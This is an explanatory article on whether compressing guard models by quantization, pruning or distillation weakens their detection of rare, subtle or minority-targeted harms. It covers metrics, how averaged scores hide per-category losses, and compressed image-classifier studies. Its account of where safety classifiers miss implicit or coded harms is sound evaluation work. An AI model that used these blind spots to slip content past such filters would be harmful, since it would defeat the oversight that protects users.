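# Does compressing guard models weaken their detection of rare harms?

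## Guard models and three ways to make them smaller

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the chatbot it protects, that screens what people ask and what the chatbot answers. The operator sends it a user's message, alone or with the chatbot's reply, and blocks or passes the text according to the verdict. Most guard models are now language models themselves, with roughly half a billion to 20 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training). Operators want a small guard model because it has to run on every message, so they compress it by storing its weights with fewer bits, cutting parts out of it, or training a smaller model to imitate it. Developers usually defend the smaller version by showing that a single overall score has barely changed. But that score may hold steady while the model gets worse at catching harms that are rare in the data, expressed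 indirectly, or aimed at minority groups.

### What a guard model reads and returns

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents the public format of the Llama Guard family. The input holds an instruction, a list of harm categories with codes from S1 to S14, the conversation, and a request to assess only the last message. The output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a second line with the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2". The category list is ordinary text in the prompt, so an operator can reword a definition or supply new categories. To judge a chatbot's reply, the guard model also needs the user's message, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on the question.

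Other developers chose different formats. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, a reply and the operator's own policy, and it labels the prompt and reply separately. Qwen3Guard, built by Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), returns a category and one of three risk levels: safe, controversial or unsafe.

Behind the verdict there is normally a number. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and for Llama Guard 3 the developers take the probability at the first output token as the score for "unsafe", as Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card explains. Mistral's guard model, which the technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) presents, makes the calculation explicit. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The model produces a raw value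 z for each of the two answers, and the score is

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

With z_yes = 2.0 and z_no = 0.5 the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The operator would block the text above at a threshold of 0.5 but let it through at 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Mistral's researchers fix the threshold at 0.5. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a paper on guard models for text and images, sets it using a validation set, a sample of labelled texts kept separate from the test set. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) is stricter and uses the highest threshold that misses no harmful item in the observed data, though this guarantee doesn't extend to other items.

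Many operators never see the score. Mozilla.ai publishes any-guardrail, a software library that runs guard models from several developers. According to its *Llama Guard* page, the library extracts the verdict and category codes by default, but not the score. An operator who uses this default accepts whichever verdict word has the higher probability, and has no threshold to adjust if a compressed version starts to pass more content than the original did.

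### What a hazard taxonomy contains

A guard model needs a definition of harm, and many developers borrow one from MLCommons, an industry association that runs benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out its standard of 12 hazard categories in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
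- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialized advice, which an operator may switch off where they do no harm.

Each category separates acceptable from unacceptable replies more finely than its name suggests. A reply counts as hate if it demeans people for a sensitive personal characteristic, but not if it demeans them for their profession or politics. Under self-harm, encouraging disordered eating is unacceptable, but encouraging someone to smoke is acceptable because injury is not the aim. Defamation requires a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, which a classifier cannot determine from the wording alone. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge.

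The benchmark has 1,000 prompts per category in each of its two prompt sets. The counts are equal by design, so they aren't a measure of how often each harm occurs in live traffic. Annotators decide only whether a reply is unacceptable under any category. Each test item's category is therefore the one its prompt was meant to probe, and the reply may violate a different one.

Taxonomies also differ between guard models. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, 13 from an earlier MLCommons list and one for abuse of code interpreters. Elections have their own category in Llama Guard 3 but fall under specialized advice in the later standard. The *Nemotron Content Safety* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation lists 22 categories for one of NVIDIA's models. To interpret a figure for "privacy" or "hate", readers therefore need to know which taxonomy was used.

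### The open guard models of late 2026, and why operators shrink them

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 remain the usual points of comparison. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer 0.6-billion-parameter guard model, lists both as widely used. Meta has since followed Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through a policy the operator writes. Releases in 2026 include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 model in June, the 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral in August, and Granite Guardian 4.1, which IBM introduces on its *Granite trust, safety and security* page.

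Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran 18 guard models, several of which come in more than one size, on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The scores below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is a measure of detection, explained at the end of this section.

| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 / 8 | 48.4 / 73.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 66.5 |
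| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 / 9 | 49.4 / 60.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 / 4 / 8 | 85.5 / 88.3 / 88.4 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 / 8 | 83.5 / 91.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 / 8 | 88.2 / 88.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 87.0 |

The smaller version of Llama Guard 3 scores almost 25 points lower than the larger one, while the smaller YuFeng-XGuard scores nearly the same as its larger version. Comparisons between families are rough because three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote and the guard models follow different policies. Comparisons within a family are more informative, and they show why an operator might choose the small version.

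The first practical reason to compress guard models is memory, which Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) identify in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* as the main bottleneck on phones. They report that the larger Llama Guard 3 takes up 14.9 gigabytes and the smaller one 2.8, while their own guard model, which combines all three compression methods, takes up 0.4 and runs on a phone's CPU. Meta still recommends the 1-billion-parameter model for such devices, even after releasing Llama Guard 4.

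On a server, the constraint is the price and delay of each check. An operator who screens both prompts and replies pays for the guard model twice per exchange. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) points out that a team using a slow or expensive model may be able to review only a fraction of its content, and that models which write out their answers take seconds per check, too long for live chat. A model that misses slightly more but checks every message can be safer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that much larger model when label quality matters more than speed.

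### Quantization: fewer bits per weight

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, commonly eight or four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the method divides the weights into groups, gives each group its own step size, and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps.

Fedorov and colleagues used a symmetric 4-bit rule in which the step for a group of weights is the group's largest absolute weight divided by 7.5. If the largest absolute weight is 0.75, for example, the step is 0.75 / 7.5 = 0.1. The software divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to an integer, and clips anything outside the range from −8 to 7 to the nearest end. To use the model, it multiplies each integer by the step.

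| Original weight | Weight / step | Stored integer | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7 (8 is out of range) | 0.7 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.3 |

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is a small change to a weight of 0.75 but reduces a weight of 0.04 to zero. A large weight also makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in its group. Adding a weight of 1.5 to the group doubles the step to 0.2, so 0.26 becomes 0.2 and every weight smaller than 0.1 becomes zero. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights but require storing more step sizes. Fedorov and colleagues used groups of 256 weights for most of the model and 32 for the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. They also rounded the values that pass between layers to 8 bits, with a new step size for each token.

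Developers can round a model's weights at two different stages. Post-training quantization rounds them after the model is finished. The simplest version rounds each weight to its nearest permitted value. More careful versions run a sample of texts, called calibration data, through the model and choose the rounding that changes its internal outputs least on that sample. The choice of texts matters because the method preserves the model's behaviour on them without taking any other text into account.

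Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while training continues, so that the weights can adapt to it. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the error, but a small change in a rounded number usually alters nothing. The standard remedy, the straight-through estimator, applies the rounding when the model computes an answer and ignores it when the training procedure computes the correction to the weights. Fedorov and colleagues trained the main matrices this way. They simply rounded the embedding table, because they had observed that this hardly changed accuracy.

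### Pruning: removing weights, neurons or layers

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, typically those already closest to zero. If half the weights are zero, the sparsity is 50%. The matrices keep their shape, and an ordinary chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so pruning makes the model faster only with hardware and software that can skip the zeros.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons or layers, and leaves a smaller model that runs faster on any machine. It needs a way to tell which units matter, and here calibration data comes in again. Fedorov and colleagues computed two scores over a few thousand batches of 256 training examples:

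- For each layer block, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector that enters it and the vector that leaves it. A value near 1 means that the block changes its input very little, which makes it a candidate for removal. (The paper's wording has "low" similarity as the sign of a removable block; the logic of the score requires high.)
- For each neuron in the blocks' inner layers, they averaged the square of its activation. Neurons with low averages contribute little on typical inputs.

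Both scores are averages over the sample, so the sample's mix of texts determines which parts of the model seem dispensable. Further training then restores some of the performance lost by removing them.

A guard model can work without most of its output layer, which a chatbot could not. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but Llama Guard needs only 20 of them to write its verdicts: "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few marks. Removing the output connections for the rest shrank the layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000, without changing the calculation for the remaining 20.

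### Distillation: training a small model on a large one's answers

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce a large teacher model's outputs on a collection of texts. These outputs can be labels or probabilities.

Suppose the teacher scores an open threat at 0.99 and a coded insult at 0.55. As labels, both are "unsafe", and training pushes the student's score towards 1 on each. If the developer uses the probabilities, the quantity to minimize for each text is

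−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)],

where t is the teacher's score and p the student's. It is lowest when p equals t, so the student learns to be confident about the threat and doubtful about the insult. That passes on more information per text, including the teacher's uncertainty and its mistakes. Fedorov and colleagues used this second kind, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard as the teacher, and report that it helped their model learn how probability spreads over the harm categories as well as the split between safe and unsafe.

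Distilled guard models are common because large ones are costly to run. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) reports that the small models often fail on "hard" examples that the large model gets right.

### An altered copy or a new model

Post-training quantization produces a copy of a model with rounded weights. For example, Meta offers an 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3-8B that is about 40% smaller, and each of its weights corresponds to one in the full model. An evaluator can run both versions on the same texts, with the same prompt and threshold, and list the texts on which the verdict changed. Because rounding is the only difference between the two versions, it explains those changes. The same inference holds for pruning if the model isn't trained further afterward.

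A distilled student is a new model. It may have started from different weights, seen different texts, and learned from a teacher whose policy differs from that of the model it replaces. If it misses more privacy violations than its teacher, the cause could be its size, its training texts or chance variation in one training run, and comparing the two models cannot separate these. The evaluator would also need a student of the same size trained without the teacher, and ideally several runs of each. Likewise, comparing the small and large versions in the table of guard models above does not isolate the effect of compression, because a 1-billion-parameter model is not a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter one. Quantization-aware training is an intermediate case, because the compressed copy has had extra training, which accounts for some of any change in detection.

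This matters for the claim that compression caused a loss, but not much to an operator who only wants to know whether the small model is good enough.

### Recall, precision, false-positive rate and F1

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts. Their results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard can be arranged in a confusion table as percentages of all prompts, which add up to 100.1 because of rounding.

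| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 46.0 | 8.8 | 54.8 |
| Harmless | 20.9 | 24.4 | 45.3 |

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the model flags: 46.0 / 54.8 = 84%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 16%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 46.0 / (46.0 + 20.9) = 69%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the model wrongly flags: 20.9 / 45.3 = 46%.
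- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 76%.

A false-positive rate of 46% would make a guard model unusable, but the benchmark probably overstates it. All the harmless prompts come from one collection of web text, where text counts as harmless if its automatic toxicity score is 0.5 or below, so many of the "errors" may be borderline cases. Labels can change a result substantially. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has an F1 of 87 on the prompts of Wu and colleagues but 38 on this benchmark.

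The cut-off matters as much. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. If they had counted them as safe, recall would have fallen from 84% to 47%, precision would have risen from 69% to 89%, and the model would have dropped from first to tenth place on recall, without any change to its weights. Similarly, a compressed model can look much worse if its scores are all slightly lower, and a new threshold may reverse most of that decline.

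Precision and F1 also depend on how common harm is in the test. More than half the prompts in this benchmark are harmful. If only 1% were, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 2%. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on this proportion, provided the kinds of harmful and harmless text stay similar.

F1 can stay the same even when compression lowers a guard model's recall, because a gain in precision can offset the loss. A guard model with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 80%. A compressed version with 90% precision and 72% recall has the same F1, but it misses 28% of harmful items instead of 20%.

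## Rare, subtle and minority-targeted harms, and how an average hides them

People who worry that compression weakens guard models tend to group together rare harms, subtle harms and harms aimed at minority groups. A harm can have one of these properties without the others. It is rare if a given collection of texts contains few examples of it. It is subtle if the wording doesn't state it openly, as when a threat is implied or an insult uses a coded term. It is minority-targeted if its victims belong to a demographic group that makes up a small share of the population or of the data.

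### Where the three properties come apart

Self-harm is often rare in training data, yet guard models detect it fairly well. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of Meta's guard model, using a dataset of 13,997 prompts, only 89 of them about self-harm. The model still scored 0.842 on self-harm, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. It scored 0.692 on sexual content, which had 283 prompts. The self-harm figure is imprecise, because the test set contained only a quarter of the data, including about 22 self-harm prompts. A good score is still plausible, because the underlying language model was trained on general text that covers suicide at length, and requests for suicide methods tend to name the subject.

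Guard models can still detect rare harms poorly if developers don't correct for their rarity. For *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on verdicts from Llama Guard 3-8B. Self-harm was also their scarcest category, with about 1,300 of some 97,000 training prompts, yet their better classifiers detected it more reliably than hate or privacy violations. To achieve this, they gave harmful examples extra weight in proportion to the square root of their scarcity, so a self-harm text counted roughly eight times as much as it otherwise would. Without this extra weighting, one small network's F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196.

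Threats are a common harm that people often express indirectly. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, guard models caught on average 78% of self-harm items, the highest recall of any category, and 43% of threats, the lowest. The benchmark had only 173 self-harm items, compared with 17,187 in the threat category (a count that seems to include harmless ones). Part of the gap in recall may come from the labels, since people labelled the self-harm items and most of the threat labels came from an automatic toxicity score.

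On the same benchmark, Llama Guard 4 misses 18.9% of "explicit" harm and 83.0% of "implicit" harm. The first figure closely matches its average miss rate across the whole categories of violence and self-harm, and the second matches its average across harassment, profanity and threats just as closely. Profanity is seldom implicit, so the gap is weak evidence that subtle harm is harder to detect.

A comparison within one category is more convincing. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had three annotators label each of 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022. Hateful tweets on which the annotators disagreed were overrepresented among those the detection models missed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, and attributes this to poor coverage of heavily disguised requests.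 However, the service's 2023 policy had no category for medical advice, and that gap may explain some of the misses.

A group's size is a poor guide to how well a model detects abuse of it, because abuse of a minority can be well represented in the data. Religious hate makes up a larger share of academic hate-speech datasets than of real tweets, and Tonneau and colleagues found it underrepresented among the misses in 10 of the 12 languages and countries they studied. Political hate, whose targets need not be minorities, was overrepresented among the misses in 10 of the 12. Detection was better where the mix of targets in the datasets resembled the mix in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but it did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled examples.

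Heavy coverage of a group can also cause false positives. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that early versions of OpenAI's moderation model classified the bare phrase "black women." as hateful. A model with this flaw catches much of the abuse aimed at the group but also blocks harmless text about it. If compression weakened the association between the group's name and hate, recall on real abuse and the false-positive rate might both fall, so an evaluator has to check both.

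### Rare in training data, in test sets or in live traffic

How rare a harm is depends on the collection of texts. Developers deliberately raise the share of harmful texts in the collections they label and test on. Markov and colleagues scored random samples of OpenAI's traffic with their current model, then sent annotators a mix of random texts, high-scoring texts and texts scoring near 0.5. This raised the share of self-harm texts about twentyfold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but the company tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide.

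| Collection | Use | Share that is self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages, 2025 (OpenAI) | live traffic | 0.05% |
| Random sample of traffic (Markov and colleagues) | live traffic | 0.09% |
| Texts selected for labelling (Markov and colleagues) | training | 1.85% |
| Student training prompts (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | training | about 1.3% |
| Benchmark of 79,331 prompts (Harsh and colleagues) | test | 0.2% |
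| Balanced test slice (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | test | 8.5% |

The definitions of self-harm differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain a 170-fold range.

When a harm is rare in the training data, the model has few examples to learn from. When it is rare in the test set, it has little effect on the overall score, and evaluators can only roughly estimate the model's recall on it. Its frequency in live traffic determines how many people a drop in recall affects. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a million messages include 500 of them. If recall on these messages fell from 0.80 to 0.50, the guard model would miss 150 more of them, regardless of how many the test set contained.

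Which harms are rare also depends on the users. To test refusals, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) combines a core of 140 prompts, ten for each of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories, with 60 harmful prompts from real chats. Even with a cap on each category, 44 of those 60 concern hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation, and none fall into seven of the categories, including privacy and indiscriminate weapons. An operator with different users might see the opposite mix.

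Harm overall is also scarcer in live traffic than in most tests. Hate made up 0.7% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled. The detection models had an average precision (another summary of the precision-recall curve) of 9.4% on these tweets, against 40% on academic datasets. Part of the drop is due to the scarcity itself, since precision falls when fewer texts are harmful.

Matching the training data to live traffic involves a trade-off. *TWGuard* (2026) compares training a guard model for Taiwan on a natural mix, in which 7.2% of texts are unsafe, with training it on a balanced mix. The natural mix gave higher precision and fewer false positives but slightly lower recall.

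### How a weighted average hides a loss

Suppose that each harmful test item belongs to one category. Let w_k be category k's share of the harmful items and R_k the recall in that category. Overall recall is then

R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + … + w_KR_K,

and a change in one category's recall moves the overall figure by that change multiplied by the category's share.

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 harmful items, 100 concern self-harm. The original guard model catches 80% of the items in every category. The compressed version catches 50 of the self-harm items instead of 80 and performs the same on the rest. Recall on self-harm falls by 0.30, but overall recall falls only from 0.800 to 0.797, a loss of 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. An average that weights 12 categories equally would fall by 0.30 / 12 = 0.025, about eight times as much, though a reader might still dismiss that as small.

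The formula also shows how large a loss a stable score can hide. If no category improves, an overall fall of 0.005 is compatible with a fall of up to 0.50 in a category that holds 1% of the items. If other categories can improve, that limit disappears. In the example above, recall on the other 99% of items would only have to rise from 0.800 to 0.803 to cancel the entire self-harm loss. An equal average of the categories would hide the loss less easily, because each of the other 11 would have to gain about 0.027.

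Such offsetting occurs between real guard models. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured recall in 12 domains and subdomains, from messaging to cybersecurity. The unweighted average over these 12 rises from 37% for Llama Guard 3-8B to 40% for Llama Guard 4. But recall on violations of the EU's AI Act falls from 38.7% to 3.8%, and on violations of its data-protection law from 24.5% to 3.4%. This is evidence about averages, not compression, because Llama Guard 4 is a new model rather than a compressed copy.

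### Micro-F1, macro-F1 and the safe-or-unsafe verdict

Evaluators usually summarize performance across several categories with one of three scores. Micro-F1 pools the correct flags, false flags and misses from all categories and computes one F1 from the totals, so common categories dominate. Macro-F1 computes an F1 for each category and takes the unweighted average. The third score uses only the safe-or-unsafe verdict, so a harmful text counts as caught even if the model flags it for the wrong reason.

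The table continues the example, with 900 test items in each of the other 11 categories and, for simplicity, no false flags on harmless text. In the middle column, the compressed model labels the 30 lost self-harm texts safe. In the last column, it flags them but assigns them to one of the common categories.

| Measure | Original | 30 texts pass as safe | 30 texts get the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
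| Self-harm recall | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Equal average of recalls | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.869 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| Recall of the unsafe verdict | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |

An operator who blocks every flagged text still blocks all those in the last column, but one who sends self-harm cases to a crisis team would miss 30 of them. In practice, the error in the middle column, calling a harmful text safe, is more common. When the classifiers of da Cruz Filho and colleagues misclassified a harmful text, they mostly called it safe, as did the 8-billion-parameter teacher.

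Plain accuracy, the share of all texts judged correctly, is even less informative, because most text is harmless. With self-harm at 0.09% of traffic, a classifier that never flags it is right 99.91% of the time. Studies outside AI safety have found similar gaps. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models that identify cell types, reports that accuracy was higher than macro-F1, and macro-F1 higher than recall on rare classes, in all nine pairings of model and dataset. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which compares text classifiers on terrorism data, the three rarest attack types make up 1.7% of the test set but show the largest differences between classifiers.

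Macro-F1 is a better average, but gains in some categories can still offset losses in others. On the balanced test slice used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scores 0.165 lower than the larger version on physical harm and 0.121 higher on hate and defamation, yet their macro-F1 scores differ by only 0.011.

A macro average also gives equal weight only to the categories that the taxonomy names. Suppose abuse of one small group makes up 5% of the hate items, and recall on it falls by 0.30. Recall for hate as a whole drops by 0.015, and the equal average over 12 categories by little more than 0.001. The average can hide missed harms that are subtly worded in the same way, since subtle wording can occur in any category and has none of its own. Medical-imaging researchers call this hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026)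 gives the example of a model whose high overall accuracy can mask its consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each category or group, but this requires test items labeled by target group and by how openly they express the harm.

### The argument in four premises

The arithmetic proves that an average can hide a loss in detection, but it doesn't prove that compression causes one. The full argument depends on four premises, and different evidence would refute each.

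1. *Compression changes some predictions far more than others.* An evaluator could refute this by running the original and the compressed model on the same texts and finding that verdicts change at about the same rate in every category, for every target group and for every kind of wording. Uneven changes would support the premise but would not yet show any harm, since a verdict can change from wrong to right.

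2. *The changes fall mainly on rare, subtle or minority-targeted cases and make detection worse.* This would be false if most changes occurred in common categories or on borderline harmless text, or if gains on the neglected harms balanced the losses. The premise would also lose much of its force if a new threshold restored recall without more false positives. Evidence is needed for each property separately: good recall on openly stated self-harm says nothing about coded insults, and the premise may hold for one and fail for the other.

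3. *This happens in guard models at the compression levels people deploy.* Damage to an image classifier that has lost nine-tenths of its weights is weak evidence about a guard model with 4-bit weights. The premise would fail if guard models at the usual bit widths, sparsities and student sizes kept their recall on each neglected harm within a margin that operators accept. Such a test would need enough items per category to reveal a larger loss.

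4. *The scores usually reported do not show it.* Developers could refute this by pointing to recall figures for each category and group, published for the compressed version as well as the original. It would also fail if large category losses in practice came with a visible drop in the overall score, as they might if compression damaged many categories at once. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* states that standard leaderboards rarely report disaggregated figures, which supports the premise for language models in general but leaves open what developers of guard models publish. If this premise alone were false, the loss would still be real, but an operator could see it before choosing the smaller model.

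## What compressed image classifiers forget

Researchers first looked for uneven damage from compression in image classifiers, models that assign each picture a label such as "canoe" or "hedgehog". Two networks trained in the same way already disagree on some pictures, so researchers must compare many compressed networks with many uncompressed ones to isolate the effect of compression. Image classifiers are small enough to train dozens of times, which makes this comparison practical.

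### Which classes change

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) carried out the founding study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Their main dataset was ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks from different random starting weights. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training, and a removed weight could return if later training made it large again. They compared these networks with 30 uncompressed ones and also tested three kinds of post-training quantization.

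For every class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, so a class that loses exactly as much accuracy as the average shows no change. This gave 30 differences for the compressed networks and 30 for the uncompressed ones. They then used Welch's t-test to check whether the two averages were further apart than variation between training runs would explain. The table counts the classes for which the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level. Its last column counts individual images whose label changed, as defined below.

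| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Changed classes, of 1,000 | Changed images, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

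Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by 0.81 points, yet accuracy on 170 classes shifted relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

These counts need a correction for chance, which the paper doesn't mention. A test at the 5% level flags about 50 of every 1,000 unaffected classes as changed. The 58 classes under 16-bit rounding are close to what chance would produce, and the 68 at 30% pruning are not far above it. The 8-bit counts are two to three times the chance level, and the count at 90% pruning is more than twelve times that level. A statistically significant change can also be small, because 30 training runs on each side of the comparison make slight shifts detectable.

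On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, pruning up to 90% of the weights affected at most two classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the network still had enough weights for such a simple task. Neither dataset is a good test of the effect on rare classes, because both have similar numbers of training pictures in each class.

### Compression-identified exemplars

To find the individual images behind these changes, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common label each image received from a set of 30 compressed networks with the most common label it received from 30 uncompressed ones. If the two labels differ, the image is a compression-identified exemplar (called a pruning-identified exemplar in the 2019 paper). The definition doesn't use the true label, so changes from wrong to right count as much as changes from right to wrong.

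The definition is sensitive to close votes. Suppose 16 uncompressed networks label a photograph "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle". If compression moves two votes from "canoe" to "paddle", the majority flips and the photograph becomes an exemplar. If the vote on another photograph goes from 30–0 to 16–14, nearly half the compressed networks now give a different label, but the photograph doesn't count as an exemplar because the majority is the same. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) added a score that measures the size of the shift by summing the absolute change in votes for each label. The first photograph scores 4 and the second 28.

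Close votes probably explain many of the exemplars on ImageNet. Rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network and changed accuracy by only 0.03 points, but it produced 2,019 exemplars, more than 30% pruning did. So about 2,000 images seem to change predicted label between any two sets of training runs. Quantizing to 8 bits or pruning by 50% doesn't produce many more exemplars than that, while pruning by 90% adds about 3,000.

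Uncompressed networks are also less accurate on exemplars, scoring 39.8% on those found at 90% pruning, compared with 76.8% on the whole test set. Part of this gap comes from how exemplars are defined, because an image that nearly every network labels correctly will rarely change its majority label after pruning.

In a human study, 85 volunteers examined 1,230 images, about half of them exemplars, without knowing which were which.

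| What the volunteers found | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Several very similar classes to choose from | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Telling apart similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, resembles the fine distinctions a guard model has to draw between a coded insult and an innocent remark, so losing that ability would matter. But people could not confirm the labels of a fifth of the exemplars, and many others showed several objects that each deserved a label. A network that switches from "canoe" to "paddle" on a picture of both is still correct. A count of exemplars therefore overstates the damage, and an evaluator needs reliable labels to find out by how much.

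Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test by adding artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs, which doesn't change the proportion of bad labels. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on clean photographs and 5 on photographs with altered brightness, but by 17 on photographs with scattered black and white dots (from 42.2% to 25.3%). This is better evidence that heavy pruning does extra harm on unusual inputs, although such noise only distantly resembles subtle wording.

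### Blond men in a celebrity dataset

In 2020, Hooker and colleagues tested whether compression also hurts underrepresented groups. They trained networks on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset to decide whether a person is blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training photographs, and blond people without the "male" label make up 14%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false-positive rate rose by 49.54% for men and by 6.32% for everyone else, relative to the uncompressed networks. The researchers concluded that compression sacrifices low-frequency attributes to preserve overall performance, and linked the result to the scarcity of blond men.

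A false positive for men is a man whom the network wrongly calls blond. The 49.54% therefore describes men who are *not* blond, and they are common in the data. Errors on the rare blond men appear in the false-negative rate. The same study gives both rates before and after pruning, as averages over ten networks:

| Measure (%) | Men | Change in points | Everyone else | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
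| False-positive rate | 0.93 → 1.39 | +0.46 | 4.12 → 4.39 | +0.27 |
| False-negative rate | 62.65 → 67.92 | +5.27 | 19.09 → 26.78 | +7.69 |
| All errors | 2.37 → 2.95 | +0.58 | 7.15 → 8.92 | +1.77 |

The increase of almost 50% is less than half a percentage point because few men were false positives to begin with. False negatives rose by much more, especially among blond people who aren't men, the larger group. Total errors grew by about a quarter both for men and for everyone else.

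Relative changes calculated from the same photographs of blond people can support opposite conclusions. After compression, the share of blond people the network missed rose by 8% among men and by 40% among everyone else, which suggests that men were less affected. But the share it recognized fell by 14% among men (from 37.4% to 32.1%) and by just under 10% among everyone else (from 80.9% to 73.2%), which suggests that men were more affected.

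The absolute fall in recall is what matters for a guard model, and pruning lowered recall by more points for the common group than for the rare one. Recall is still far lower for blond men, but nearly all of that gap existed before compression. The figure for blond men is also imprecise. The test set has about 20,000 photographs, and if they are as rare there as in the training data, about 170 show blond men, so a 5.3-point rise in the miss rate amounts to about nine photographs.

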